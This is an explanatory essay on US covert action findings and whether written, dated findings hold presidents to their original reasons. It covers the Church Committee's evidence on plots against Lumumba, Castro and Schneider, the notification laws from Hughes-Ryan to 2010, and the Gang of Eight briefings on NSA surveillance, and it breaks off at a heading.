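# Written covert action findings and whether they hold secret decisions to their original reasons

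## Covert action, deniability and why a written reason might matter

A covert action is an operation in which the US government tries to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. Such operations range from secretly subsidizing a foreign newspaper to arming a rebel force. Under US law, a president may order a covert action only after signing a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding is secret, and in exceptional cases the president may show it to as few as eight members of Congress.

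A government that announces a policy usually has to give its reasons at the time, and critics can compare its later explanations with them. When both the decision and the reasons are secret, outsiders learn the reasons years later, if ever, from people who already know how things turned out. An official whose operation failed has a motive to recall a modest aim, and one whose operation succeeded may recall having foreseen the success. A written finding is dated before the outcome, so in principle someone can check later accounts against it. Whether this holds anyone to their original reasons is an open question, and the case that it might starts with what happened when there was no written finding.

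### What makes an action covert

Congress did not define covert action in law until 1991. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role will be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. An operation must have both the aim of influence and a hidden sponsor to count.

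The primary purpose of secret intelligence collection is to learn something, so it does not count as covert action. An officer who pays a foreign minister for cabinet papers is collecting intelligence, but paying the same minister to block a treaty is covert action, even if the money and the meeting place are identical. In *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*, the former CIA lawyer Radsan (2009) separates covert action from the agency's core work of collecting and analyzing intelligence, and calls it a third option for presidents, between diplomacy and combat.

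Traditional military activities also fall outside the definition, however secret they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) distinguishes operations by what their planners conceal, which is the activity in a clandestine operation and the sponsor's identity in a covert one. If a commando team approaches in secret and its government announces the raid the next morning, the operation is clandestine and needs no finding. The Service's earlier report *Covert Action* (1996) warned that the line between military special operations and covert action is not always clear, and that Congress and the executive could disagree about what the executive had to report. When officials treat an operation as a traditional military activity, there is no finding against which anyone can later check their reasons.

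### Plausible denial

From the beginning, US covert action was meant to conceal the government's role. In June 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials, issued directive NSC 10/2. According to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, the council defined covert operations as those planned so that outsiders would see no US responsibility and the government could "plausibly disclaim" any that came to light. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* lists the permitted methods, which included propaganda, sabotage and help for guerrillas, but not espionage or combat by regular forces. The council kept the deniability wording in NSC 5412/2, the basic authority for CIA covert operations from 1955 to 1970.

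Plausible denial began as a way to mislead other countries, and officials later used it inside their own government. The Senate's Church Committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, traced this change when it investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. Its report that year, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders*, is still the best account of how plausible denial affected written records.

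Approval was often informal. From 1955 a subcommittee of four senior officials, the Special Group, was supposed to rule on covert operations, and its chairman usually decided which ones the president needed to see. The senators described the group as one of the "circuit breakers" that kept such matters out of the Oval Office. An internal CIA memorandum called the procedures of 1955 to 1963 "somewhat cloudy". CIA officers never told the Special Group that they had hired gangsters to kill Fidel Castro, and in 1970 President Nixon told the agency not to consult the group's successor about a coup in Chile.

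When officials did speak to a president, they may have spoken in hints. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations until early 1962, described how he thought Allen Dulles, the agency's director, would have told President Eisenhower about the Castro plot. Dulles would have hinted that something of the sort was under way, so that the president could cancel it or let it continue without being asked to endorse it explicitly. Bissell stressed that he was guessing, and Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, found such a conversation "completely unlikely".

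Officials deliberately left details out of the minutes. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, said that in highly sensitive cases the minute-takers would omit the subject altogether. According to the Special Group's minutes for August 25, 1960, Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's security adviser, said his "associates" had very strong feelings about Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the newly independent Congo. Fifteen years later, Gray and the group's secretary both testified that "associates" meant Eisenhower.

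### The search for an order

The Church Committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses and read files from the CIA, the White House and the presidential libraries. It established that US officials had plotted to kill Lumumba and Castro, but could not establish whether any president had told them to.

The Lumumba case came closest to tying a president to an assassination order. Robert Johnson, a staff member who took notes at National Security Council meetings, testified that in the summer of 1960 he heard Eisenhower say something he took as an order to assassinate Lumumba. He could not recall the exact words but remembered his shock. Johnson wrote the memorandum of that discussion himself, and thought he had probably used a euphemism or left the remark out. In the memorandum for August 18, the most likely date, Eisenhower's only remarks about Lumumba concern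 keeping United Nations troops in the Congo. Douglas Dillon of the State Department, who was also there, recalled no clear order but thought it "perfectly possible" that Dulles had taken strong language about getting rid of Lumumba as permission to kill him.

A week after that meeting, the Special Group agreed not to rule out "any particular kind of activity" that might help get rid of Lumumba. The next day Dulles cabled the CIA's officer in the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was an urgent objective, and in September the agency delivered poison there. Nobody used it. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba in January 1961, and the senators found no sign of American involvement in his death.

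The senators listed four possible readings of the gap in the record. Eisenhower may have given an order that the note-takers omitted, he may have hinted and meant the hint as an order, Dulles may have read an order into words not meant as one, or Eisenhower may have wanted only contingency planning. They judged the evidence strong enough for "a reasonable inference" that Eisenhower had authorized the plot, but declined to conclude that he had. Government historians were less hesitant in the official record of US policy in the Congo. The State Department's *Editorial Note* to that volume traces authorization for the assassination planning to Eisenhower's statements on August 18. The volume appeared only after a two-decade review, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Two-Decade Review Yields History of Covert Action in Congo* recounts, and the authority it identifies is still only what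 Eisenhower said in a meeting.

The evidence of who had authorized the plots against Castro was less clear. Church offered Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, three possible explanations: the CIA had run out of control, a secret channel had bypassed the chain of command, or the agency's officers had misunderstood the limits of their authority. McNamara thought the CIA was a disciplined organization, rejected the idea of a misunderstanding, and had never heard of an authorization. He said he could not reconcile these things.

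The lack of written records hurt officials who had done nothing wrong as much as it protected those who had. If Eisenhower or Kennedy gave no order, the sparse minutes left them without proof of that.

A fuller record did not settle everything either. In October 1970 the CIA was trying, on Nixon's instructions, to provoke a coup in Chile that would keep Salvador Allende from becoming president. Plotters it had encouraged shot General René Schneider, the army commander, who opposed a coup, while trying to kidnap him. He died three days later. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, testified that he had called off the coup effort at a meeting on October 15, a week before the shooting. CIA officials testified that the White House had never called it off. A memorandum of the meeting records Kissinger telling the agency to drop one unpromising plot for the time being and to keep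 up the pressure on "every Allende weak spot in sight". The next day the agency cabled Santiago that a coup was "firm and continuing policy".

That looks damaging to Kissinger's account, but the CIA wrote both documents. Kissinger accepted the memorandum as substantially correct but pointed out that its writers had a strong incentive to preserve as much of their own authority as they could. The senators left open what the White House knew after October 15. They also had an incomplete file. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA withheld records of $35,000 in hush money it had paid to Schneider's killers.

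### How reasons change afterwards

All these memoranda, minutes and cables are contemporaneous records, made when the decision was taken or soon after, before its outcome was known. A finding is also a contemporaneous record, but it has to meet stricter conditions. Congress first required findings in 1974, after the operations that Church investigated. The U.S. Code now requires a finding to be in writing. In an emergency, an immediate written record of the decision is enough if a finding follows within 48 hours. Apart from that exception, a president may not use a finding to approve something that has already happened.

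Such a record might guard against later rationalization, which means giving a reason that was not the reason at the time, or reshaping the original one to fit the outcome. People can do this in good faith. Richard Goodwin, a Kennedy aide, told the Church Committee's staff in May 1975 that he remembered a meeting in early 1961 at which someone had brought up killing Castro. After reading the documents, he changed the date to August 10, 1962, and said he had misremembered it.

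General Edward Lansdale, who ran the campaign against Castro, recalled that those present at the same meeting had reacted to the idea with "hell no", but three days after it he asked the CIA for a plan that included "liquidation of leaders". When a senator asked him why, he cited the arrival of Soviet technicians in Cuba and a need that might arise later. Later that day he testified that he could not remember his reasons and that the question baffled him. His first answer may have been a true memory or a sensible reason he put together in 1975 for something he did in 1962, and Lansdale himself may not have known which.

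Someone who deliberately substitutes a reason knows the old one and offers another, but a listener without documents cannot tell this from honest misremembering. A record made at the time can correct an honest witness, as it did Goodwin, though the senators noted how hard it was to tell a refreshed memory from speculation. It can only contradict a dishonest witness, and someone who expects to be contradicted can tamper with the record in advance. William Harvey, the CIA officer who received Lansdale's request, cut the words about liquidation out of it and complained of the "stupidity" of writing such things down. A decision-maker can also write down a presentable purpose and act on another, so that the stated purpose is false from the start.

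Sometimes there is no original reason to recover. John McCone, Dulles's successor, wrote in 1967 that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, who ran covert operations under McCone, took the same kind of language as authority to kill. The two men could have disagreed without either having forgotten or lied, because the instruction was loose enough to carry both meanings. Remembering it accurately would not have made it more precise.

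### Four things an advance record could do

Arguments for written reasons tend to combine several benefits that can be separated. The covert operations of 1960 to 1970 include a fairly clear example of each.

An advance record could make people think harder, because a bad reason looks worse in writing. The document doesn't have to survive for this to work, since a president who drafts a reason and then burns it has still had to work through it. McCone testified that in August 1962 Lansdale's written phrase moved him to telephone McNamara and insist on withdrawing the memorandum. The episode also shows how the effect can backfire. Harvey may have concluded that McCone objected to the paper and not to the killing, in which case the prospect of a record led him to write less.

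A written reason could prevent officials from later substituting a better one. The Special Group's minutes of August 25, 1960 did roughly that. They record the aim of getting rid of Lumumba and the refusal to rule out any means, so no witness could later deny those words. However, they do not identify the president, whose feelings prompted them.

A signature can establish who is responsible for a decision without recording the reason for it. On August 19, 1960, Bissell signed a cable to the Congo about an operation to replace Lumumba's government. It read "You are authorized proceed with operation," which shows who gave permission but not why.

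Finally, a record could let other people judge a decision by its results, if it contains an objective or forecast specific enough to be wrong and someone independent reads it. On October 9, 1970, the CIA's station in Santiago predicted that shooting Schneider in an abduction attempt would "rally the Army firmly behind the flag of constitutionalism". The cable gave no reason for the operation, and headquarters encouraged the plotters despite the warning. The attack came on October 22, and two days later the Chilean Congress confirmed Allende as president. Five years later, the senators read the cable and concluded that the prediction had been correct.

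## What the law requires a finding to say and when

Congress built the present rules on findings in four steps, in 1974, 1980, 1991 and 2010. From 1974, a president had to make a determination and Congress had to hear about the operation, but no statute required the determination to be in writing until 1991.

### From Hughes-Ryan to a written finding

In December 1974, after press reports about CIA operations in Chile, the U.S. Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment as one section of a foreign aid law. It barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, apart from those meant solely to obtain necessary intelligence, "unless and until the President finds" that each one is important to national security. The president also had to report a "description and scope" of each operation to the appropriate committees of Congress "in a timely fashion".

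This seriously weakened plausible denial. The director of the CIA could no longer lawfully act on a hint like the one Bissell imagined Dulles giving Eisenhower, because the money depended on the president's own judgment. But a president could still "find" something in conversation and leave no record of it. The report to Congress had to describe the operation, but the amendment did not mention the president's reasons for it. The rule covered only the CIA, and it did not apply during a declared war or when a president used force under the War Powers Resolution.

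*Covert Action Reporting to the Congress*, a paper in the CIA's files, set out two opposing views of the new law, that it was a reasonable limit on the executive and that it intruded on a presidential power Congress did not share. Presidents and senators were still arguing about this in 1991.

Congress revised the system in October 1980, in section 407 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1981* (1980). These provisions are usually called the Intelligence Oversight Act, after the bill they follow, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980). The heads of all agencies involved in intelligence now had to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about operations that had not yet begun. A president could restrict advance notice to eight congressional leaders. If he gave no advance notice, he had to inform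 the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he had waited.

Congress repealed Hughes-Ryan in two steps, though some accounts date the repeal to 1980 and others to 1991. The 1980 Act struck out the amendment's reporting clause and its wartime exemption but left the ban on spending without a presidential finding. Congress repealed the rest in August 1991, in a section of the *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) headed "Repeal of Hughes-Ryan Amendment." Between 1980 and 1991, therefore, every agency had to report its covert operations, but only the CIA needed a finding to spend money on one.

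The requirement to put findings in writing first came from presidential orders. In January 1985, President Reagan issued a secret directive, NSDD 159, that required written findings, but arms sales to Iran began later that year without one. In October 1987, after the scandal over those sales, he issued NSDD 286, which required written findings except in emergencies and banned retroactive findings, which claim to authorize actions already carried out. Neither directive could bind a president who wanted to avoid it, because a president can waive or replace his own directives, even in secret.

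The senators had also tried informal agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), William Casey, who ran the CIA under Reagan, signed an accord with members of the Senate committee on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 the two sides added a promise of advance notice whenever an ongoing operation was about to receive significant military equipment for the first time. Several months earlier, Reagan had reportedly signed a finding that authorized the secret transfer of missiles to Iran.

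Congress turned the main requirements into law with the 1991 Act. The final text had bipartisan support in the House, which approved it by 419 votes to 4 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > House > Vote 228*, 1991).

### The test, the writing and the clock

Most of the conditions now in the U.S. Code block some way around the earlier laws, and most of them leave another one open.

Hughes-Ryan contained only half of the present test, the judgment about national security. The added words about "identifiable foreign policy objectives" rule out an operation that nobody can connect to a policy, such as one that an agency wants mainly because it has the means. But an objective can be identifiable without being identified in the finding. The statute requires a finding to "specify" which agencies will take part and whether outsiders will, but it doesn't use that verb for the objectives. A president who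 read it literally could repeat the statute's wording and sign without naming an objective. On a stricter reading, a president cannot set out a determination about objectives without saying what they are. The committees cannot settle the point by rejecting a vague finding, because the 1991 Act says that an operation does not need their approval.

The writing requirement stops officials from claiming afterwards that the president had approved something aloud. It sets no minimum length or level of detail. The president must also give a signed copy to the chairman of each intelligence committee, so that nobody can erase the record by destroying the White House's copy. But when a president withholds advance notice, the statute sets no separate deadline for handing over the copies, so executive officials may hold all of them for a time.

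In an emergency, a president has 48 hours to sign a written finding, but his decision must be recorded in writing immediately, which prevents him from inventing it during that time. The record only has to show what he decided. He can wait until the finding to state the objective, and by then he may already know how the operation began. The 48-hour deadline applies to writing the finding, not to telling Congress.

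The ban on retroactive findings extends to "any aspect" of a covert action that has already occurred. Without those words, officials might use a finding for the rest of an operation to approve what they had already done. The ban covers only permission, so a president can still sign a new finding for the next phase that states a different objective. Readers who see only the new document will not know that the aim has changed.

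Backdating is another danger, because the statute does not list a date among a finding's required contents. Congress partly addressed this in 2010 by requiring presidents to record which members received each finding and on what day. The White House keeps this record, but the members know when they read the finding, so a false date would go unchallenged only if they stayed silent.

The 1991 Act also kept the spending restriction in Hughes-Ryan and widened it. No department or agency may spend any funds on a covert action before there is a finding, whether or not Congress appropriated the money. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rule by using gifts or sales revenue, but the rule does not cover money that a foreign government spends directly.

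### Participants, illegality and changes of plan

Under Hughes-Ryan, officials could avoid the requirement for a finding by giving a job to someone outside the CIA. A finding must now name every department, agency or entity that will fund the action or take part "in any significant way". Government employees and contractors from outside the CIA who take part must follow either the CIA's rules or written rules adopted by their own agency. Someone still has to decide what counts as significant, and those who want to leave a participant out of the finding have a reason to judge its contribution small.

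The rule for foreign governments and private parties is looser. A finding must state whether the president expects to use any, but it doesn't have to name them. Members of Congress might learn that a third country will be involved without learning which one, a large omission if the operation depends on that government's goodwill. The committees can ask for the name, and agencies must provide requested information, subject to the protection of sensitive sources and methods.

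A finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute, so officials cannot argue that the president's signature overrode the law. The clause does not cover treaties or the laws of other countries, and covert action often breaks other countries' laws. The clause also does not provide for a judge to rule on a finding before the operation starts, so in practice the executive's own lawyers decide what is legal. Since 2010 the committees have had an express right to ask for the legal basis of an operation, so those lawyers must at least have a legal argument for it.

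The law forbids any covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Because the ban depends on intent, planting a story abroad is not automatically illegal for the CIA if American newspapers then repeat it. The stated purpose matters legally in such a case, so a president has a reason to word it carefully.

An old finding could in theory cover almost anything done in the same country, so the president must notify Congress of a "significant change" in an approved action, or of a "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. In practice a memorandum of notification, a document that modifies or extends a finding, often does this work. The notice has had to be in writing since 2010, when Congress also listed what a president must consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant:

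- a significant risk of loss of life
- an expansion of existing authorities
- significant spending
- a separate duty to notify Congress about the funding
- a risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- foreseeable serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked

The statute's list does not include a new objective. A change of aim is arguably the most significant change there is, and the general wording may well cover it. But if a program began as support for a friendly political party and gradually became an effort to bring down the government, with the same people receiving similar sums throughout, the president could tell himself that nothing on the list had happened. This is probably the gap in the statute that matters most for later rationalization, because purposes that shift slowly are the easiest to misremember.

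### How late is "timely"?

A finding that only the president's staff has seen is weaker evidence than one that Congress read before the operation began. Presidents and Congress fought for five years over when Congress should be notified.

The dispute began with the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). Charles Cooper, who headed the department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinion that December to defend Reagan's decision to keep the Iran operation from Congress for months.

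Cooper argued that the Constitution gives the president control of foreign affairs except where it expressly gives Congress a share. He relied heavily on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. In his view, a statute that cut into this power would be void. To avoid that result, he argued, lawyers should read any ambiguous statute to leave the president as much discretion as its words allow.

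Cooper considered "timely" ambiguous. The same section of the 1980 Act used the phrase "fully and currently informed", which the Senate committee took to mean notice without delay, but the committee did not interpret "in a timely fashion" that way. Cooper concluded that notice was timely if the president gave it as soon as he judged that disclosure would not interfere with the operation's success. That left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give notice.

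The argument has weak points, and Cooper recorded several of them himself. *Curtiss-Wright* concerned an arms embargo that Congress had authorized, so others had treated its sweeping remarks about presidential power as nonbinding asides. During the 1980 debate Senator Walter Huddleston, the bill's sponsor, said that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but "would not be able to claim the identical authority" to withhold timely notice. Huddleston wanted the committees to hear "as soon as possible". Cooper attributed this to Huddleston's narrow personal view of the president's powers. Cooper also admitted in a footnote that he had worked under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to analyze the arguments on both sides.

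The opinion made the finding much less reliable as a contemporaneous record. On Cooper's reading, a president could keep a finding from everyone outside the executive branch until the operation was over. Congress would then first see the stated purpose after the president knew the result, and would have only his staff's word for when he had signed it.

Senator William Cohen of Maine pressed for a fixed deadline for notifying Congress. Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, told the president in a memorandum, *Letter to Senator Cohen Setting Forth Our Position on the Statutory Requirement*, that Cohen had offered to drop legislation for notice within 48 hours if the White House returned to the "original, mutually-shared interpretation" of timely notice. Cohen also sponsored an amendment to stop the CIA from spending its contingency reserve without telling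 Congress first. Cooper had argued that a president could draw on that reserve without notice, although one funding provision, read literally, suggested otherwise. Scowcroft wanted the amendment removed.

Bush replied to Cohen and Senator David Boren in October 1989 that he expected to give advance notice in almost all cases and to give notice within a few days in the rest. If he waited longer, he would be relying on his constitutional authority. The promise was useful, but it conceded nothing about what the statute meant. When Senator Frank Murkowski later proposed wording on timely notice for the report accompanying the 1991 Act, a draft reply from the White House expressed disappointment at having to discuss the issue again.

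In November 1990 Bush refused to sign the first version of that Act, so it did not become law. His memorandum of disapproval objected to the bill's handling of timely notice, but mainly to its new definition of covert action (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The definition would have included any "request" by the United States to a foreign government or a private citizen to carry out a covert action on its behalf. Bush thought this would regulate ordinary diplomacy.

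Congress dropped the reference to requests and passed the bill again in 1991. As a result, a president who only encourages an ally to do something with its own people and money can argue that there is no American covert action and therefore no need for a finding. The earlier version of the bill was meant to prevent this.

As a compromise on notice, the 1991 Act kept the 1980 Act's disputed phrase, "in a timely fashion". In his signing statement, also held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), Bush said that the provision made no substantive change to existing law and that he would proceed as his letters described. Congress did remove wording Cooper had relied on, which made the duty to inform the committees subject to the authorities that the Constitution confers on each branch. But Cooper's argument rested mainly on the Constitution itself, which Congress can't change by statute.

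The 2010 amendments also left "timely" undefined. They mainly tightened the rules on restricted notice, under which only a handful of leaders see the finding. They also required that a president reporting a finding before an operation do so in writing. Until then, the finding itself had to be written, but an official could report it orally.

### Reasons for secrecy, but few for the action

The present statute uses the word "reasons" several times, always in connection with secrecy. A president who gives no advance notice must provide "a statement of the reasons". A president who shows a finding only to the congressional leadership must explain the restriction in writing, and again within 180 days if it is to continue. The statute requires nothing comparable for the operation itself, so a president who wants to arm a rebel force and hide the decision from most members of the intelligence committees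 must justify the secrecy in more detail than the decision.

A finding needs no reasoning beyond the determination and whatever objective the president names. The president does not have to cite evidence, list rejected alternatives, predict what will happen, or say what result would count as success or failure. The section requires only one forward-looking plan, added in 2014: presidents must decide in writing how to respond if a type of covert activity becomes public without authorization. That plan could include a prepared public explanation, which would give officials a second account of their motives before anyone asked for the one in the finding.

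Regulations do not fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the intelligence agencies have a directive on how to notify Congress of their other activities, but none for covert action. The existing directive calls for a written account of the circumstances and an explanation of why they matter.

One reason to keep findings short is that every added page could leak, and a detailed list of doubts would help the target of the operation. Another is that the analysis may already exist in agency proposals and legal memoranda that the committees can request. But those papers record their authors' views. If a CIA analyst predicted failure and the president signed anyway, the analyst's memorandum does not show which parts of it the president believed.

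President Carter's finding of July 3, 1979, on Afghanistan, which the State Department has since published, shows how little a finding can contain. Rebels were then fighting the country's communist government, and the Soviet invasion was nearly six months away. Carter certified that the operation was important to national security and told the director of the CIA to report it to Congress. He authorized support for the rebels' propaganda, radio broadcasts to Afghans through other countries, and cash or non-military supplies for the rebels, provided directly or through third countries. The finding includes no objective, and Hughes-Ryan did not require one.

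The finding is still useful for checking claims about what the United States did. Its text allows only non-military supplies, which counts against the claim that Carter authorized weapons for the rebels in July 1979. It does not help with claims about why he approved the aid. In 1998 Zbigniew Brzezinski, who had been Carter's national security adviser, told the French magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* that he had written to the president on the day of the signing to say that the aid would lead to a Soviet military intervention. In the interview, whose printed text he later disputed, he also said the operation had drawn the Soviets into a trap. By then the Soviet Union had lost the war and collapsed, which may have given him a reason to present the outcome as planned.

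A finding under the present law might have named an objective such as limiting Soviet influence in the region. That objective would fit a plan to help the rebels hold out and a plan to provoke an invasion equally well. Readers could have told the two plans apart only if the finding had recorded what Carter expected the Soviets to do, which no version of the law has required.

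## The Gang of Eight as readers of secret reasons

Only someone who has read a finding can compare it with what a president says later. For most covert actions, every member of the two congressional intelligence committees can read the finding. For the most sensitive ones, the law lets the president limit access to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight.

The Gang of Eight arrangement dates from 1980 and grew out of a failed military mission to rescue American embassy staff held hostage in Iran. President Jimmy Carter told no one in Congress about the plan because he feared a leak, and the CIA's director briefed the intelligence committees afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, most members accepted the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, saw it as a sign of distrust. He suggested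 that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

### How restricted notification works

The president must first determine that limiting access is "essential" to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The U.S. Code does not define those circumstances, and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree that they exist. In 1991 House and Senate negotiators wrote in their explanatory report that presidents should restrict notice only for actions of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life. They also wrote that they expected a president to be just as strict about who knew within his own administration. They did not put either expectation in the statute.

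The president then reports the finding to the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and to the top Democrat and top Republican in each chamber. In the House, the majority party's top member is the Speaker. Each pair has one member from each party, so half of the eight always come from the party opposed to the president. He may also include other congressional leaders.

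Since 2010, a written statement of the reasons for the restriction must accompany the finding. The law already required a statement, but did not say that it must be in writing. The 2010 amendments also require the president to tell the members left out that a restricted finding exists, so they at least know there is something to ask about. He must give them a general description of the finding, but can keep it as vague as his reasons for secrecy require.

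Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both full committees or submit a new statement of why he cannot. Under the Code, that statement goes only to the eight, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as going to all committee members. The president can renew the restriction any number of times, so it can outlast the operation.

The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight leaders themselves to decide when to inform the full committees. Senator Huddleston told the Senate that the leaders would do this under procedures that the committees would write. The committees' rules contain no such procedures, and in 2013 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the eight had ever made that decision. In 2009 the House committee tried to transfer the power to restrict briefings from the president to the committees. President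 Obama's advisers said they would recommend a veto, and Congress passed the Senate's milder changes instead.

The law also gives a president who mainly wants secrecy an odd incentive to notify the eight in advance. He can then limit notice to them for as long as he renews his reasons, whereas if he gives no advance notice, he must later inform both full committees.

### The Gang of Four

Officials use a looser practice for sensitive activities that are not covert action, such as intelligence collection. They brief only the chairmen and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, known as the Gang of Four. No statute provides for these briefings, and the committees' rules do not mention them. The Congressional Research Service explains that the briefings rest on a custom older than the committees. Observers described the early ones as oral and often cursory, with one or two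 senior staff members in the room.

A Gang of Four briefing on intelligence collection involves no finding, no written reasons for the restriction and no review after 180 days. The executive sometimes briefs all eight leaders on such activities, also by custom. The best-known disputes about what congressional leaders knew concern what officials said in small meetings, so a signed statement of purpose could not settle them.

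### What a reader can do

The eight cannot stop an operation. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision to that effect in 1980.

They also work under restrictions that the statute does not impose. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members at these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. According to members of Congress, any such procedures exist because the executive branch insisted on them. The ban on notes hinders later checking the most. A leader who writes nothing down can compare the administration's account only with memory, which can fail, as Richard Goodwin's did about a meeting at which someone had proposed killing Castro.

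Members can still object privately. Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2009, rejected colleagues' claims that they were powerless ("This is nuts"). He said he had once complained to Bush and got a policy changed. A private objection works only if the president cares what that member thinks, and it may leave no trace.

Funding gives the eight more influence, but it works slowly. The CIA usually starts a covert action with its contingency reserve, which it can spend without asking Congress, so the eight cannot use funding to stop an action from starting. The agency generally has to ask for more money each year to refill the reserve. The eight could then urge the intelligence committees to refuse, but they would first have to tell those committees about the operation. The intelligence committees also only authorize spending, while the defense committees control the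 appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) points out. Members also need to know where the money goes. In July 2026, Intelligence Online's *La Commission sur le renseignement de la Chambre réclame un contrôle* (2026) reported on a House bill to tighten the tracking of intelligence spending after a large fraud at the CIA.

Congress has occasionally gone further and legislated. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* gives the example of Reagan's secret support for the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. Edward Boland, chairman of the House committee, backed a ban on actions "for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government", and in 1984 Congress cut off funding for the rebels altogether. Because the first ban depended on purpose, the administration's stated aim became legally important.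 But Boland acted after the details had reached the newspapers and other members had introduced a bill. A leader who is the only informed person in the chamber would find it much harder to start that process.

A later inquiry needs a majority, or at least a willing chairman. In February 2006, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted a vote on whether to investigate a secret surveillance program. Rockefeller said the Republican chairman used a procedural maneuver to prevent the vote (*Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's failure to vote*, 2006).

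### The letter in the sealed envelope

Rockefeller's interest in that program went back to 2003. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Bush had authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without court orders and to collect telephone and e-mail records in bulk. The program needed no finding because it was intelligence collection. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that in October 2002 the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, publicly urged members of Congress to ask their constituents where the line between security and liberty should be. When he said this, 13 of the 15 senators on the committee and 18 of the 20 House members did not know that the program existed.

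Vice President Dick Cheney and intelligence officials briefed Rockefeller and the three other committee leaders on July 17, 2003. Rockefeller wrote Cheney a letter by hand the same day, but Cheney never replied. According to the journalist James Risen, administration officials had told Rockefeller that he would have to write the letter himself. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." He also told Cheney that he was keeping a copy "in a sealed envelope", a line that NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* later quoted.

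The program became public in December 2005, and Bush defended it by saying that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. Rockefeller then released the letter, which the Federation of American Scientists (2005) took as showing that the suggestion of congressional approval was hollow. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefing. He said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that a senator has significant tools and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools." Roberts had a point, because the letter is good evidence that Rockefeller had doubts in July 2003 but does not show that he pressed them afterwards.

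Cheney gave his own version in January 2009, in The White House's *Live Television Interview of the Vice President by Bob Schieffer* (2009). He recalled asking the leaders whether the program should continue and whether it needed authorization from Congress. He said everyone in the room had agreed to it and nobody objected. He dismissed Rockefeller's letter as "a bit of a CYA letter", written for self-protection, and said Rockefeller had lost it and had to ask Cheney's office for a copy. NBC News had reported in 2005 that Rockefeller retrieved the letter from a secure space in the committee's own offices.

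Cheney may have been describing a meeting on March 10, 2004, eight months after the letter. If so, both men could be right, since Rockefeller could have objected in writing in 2003 and kept quiet at the 2004 meeting. The letter also does not establish when Rockefeller first heard of the program. His staff said in 2005 that he heard of it the day he wrote to Cheney (UPI, 2005), but Adler and colleagues date his first briefing to January 2003.

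### Notes by the briefing side

The White House called all eight leaders to the March 2004 meeting because the acting attorney general had refused to certify that the program was legal. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, Hayden decided the next day to continue the program, partly because the members he had briefed supported it. But Adler and colleagues found no officially released record of the briefing beyond the fact that it took place.

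According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008), Bush told Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, to make a record. A few days later, probably over the weekend, Gonzales wrote notes in a spiral notebook on how the leaders had responded. When he became attorney general in 2005, he took the notes with him without telling anyone at the White House and kept them at home for a time.

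The emptywheel blog post *Is Cheney Relying on Gonzales Retroactive Notes* (2008) argued that Gonzales had tailored the notes to support his and Cheney's story. This is a suspicion, and the notes may be accurate. But Gonzales wrote them during a legal crisis over the program, for a president who needed the leaders' support, and a delay of several days gave him time to learn which details would matter.

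A more useful document was a routine four-page memorandum from 2006, reported by CBS News, in which the director of national intelligence had listed who attended which briefings on the surveillance program. The list included the March 10 meeting, although Gonzales testified to senators in July 2007 that the March 2004 dispute had been about other intelligence activities. He still had some room to argue, because the administration used the program's public name for the interception of calls and messages, while the Justice Department's objection seems to have concerned the bulk collection of e-mail records. Such a list can show who attended a briefing, but if it describes the subject loosely, people can still argue about what was discussed.

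### What Nancy Pelosi heard

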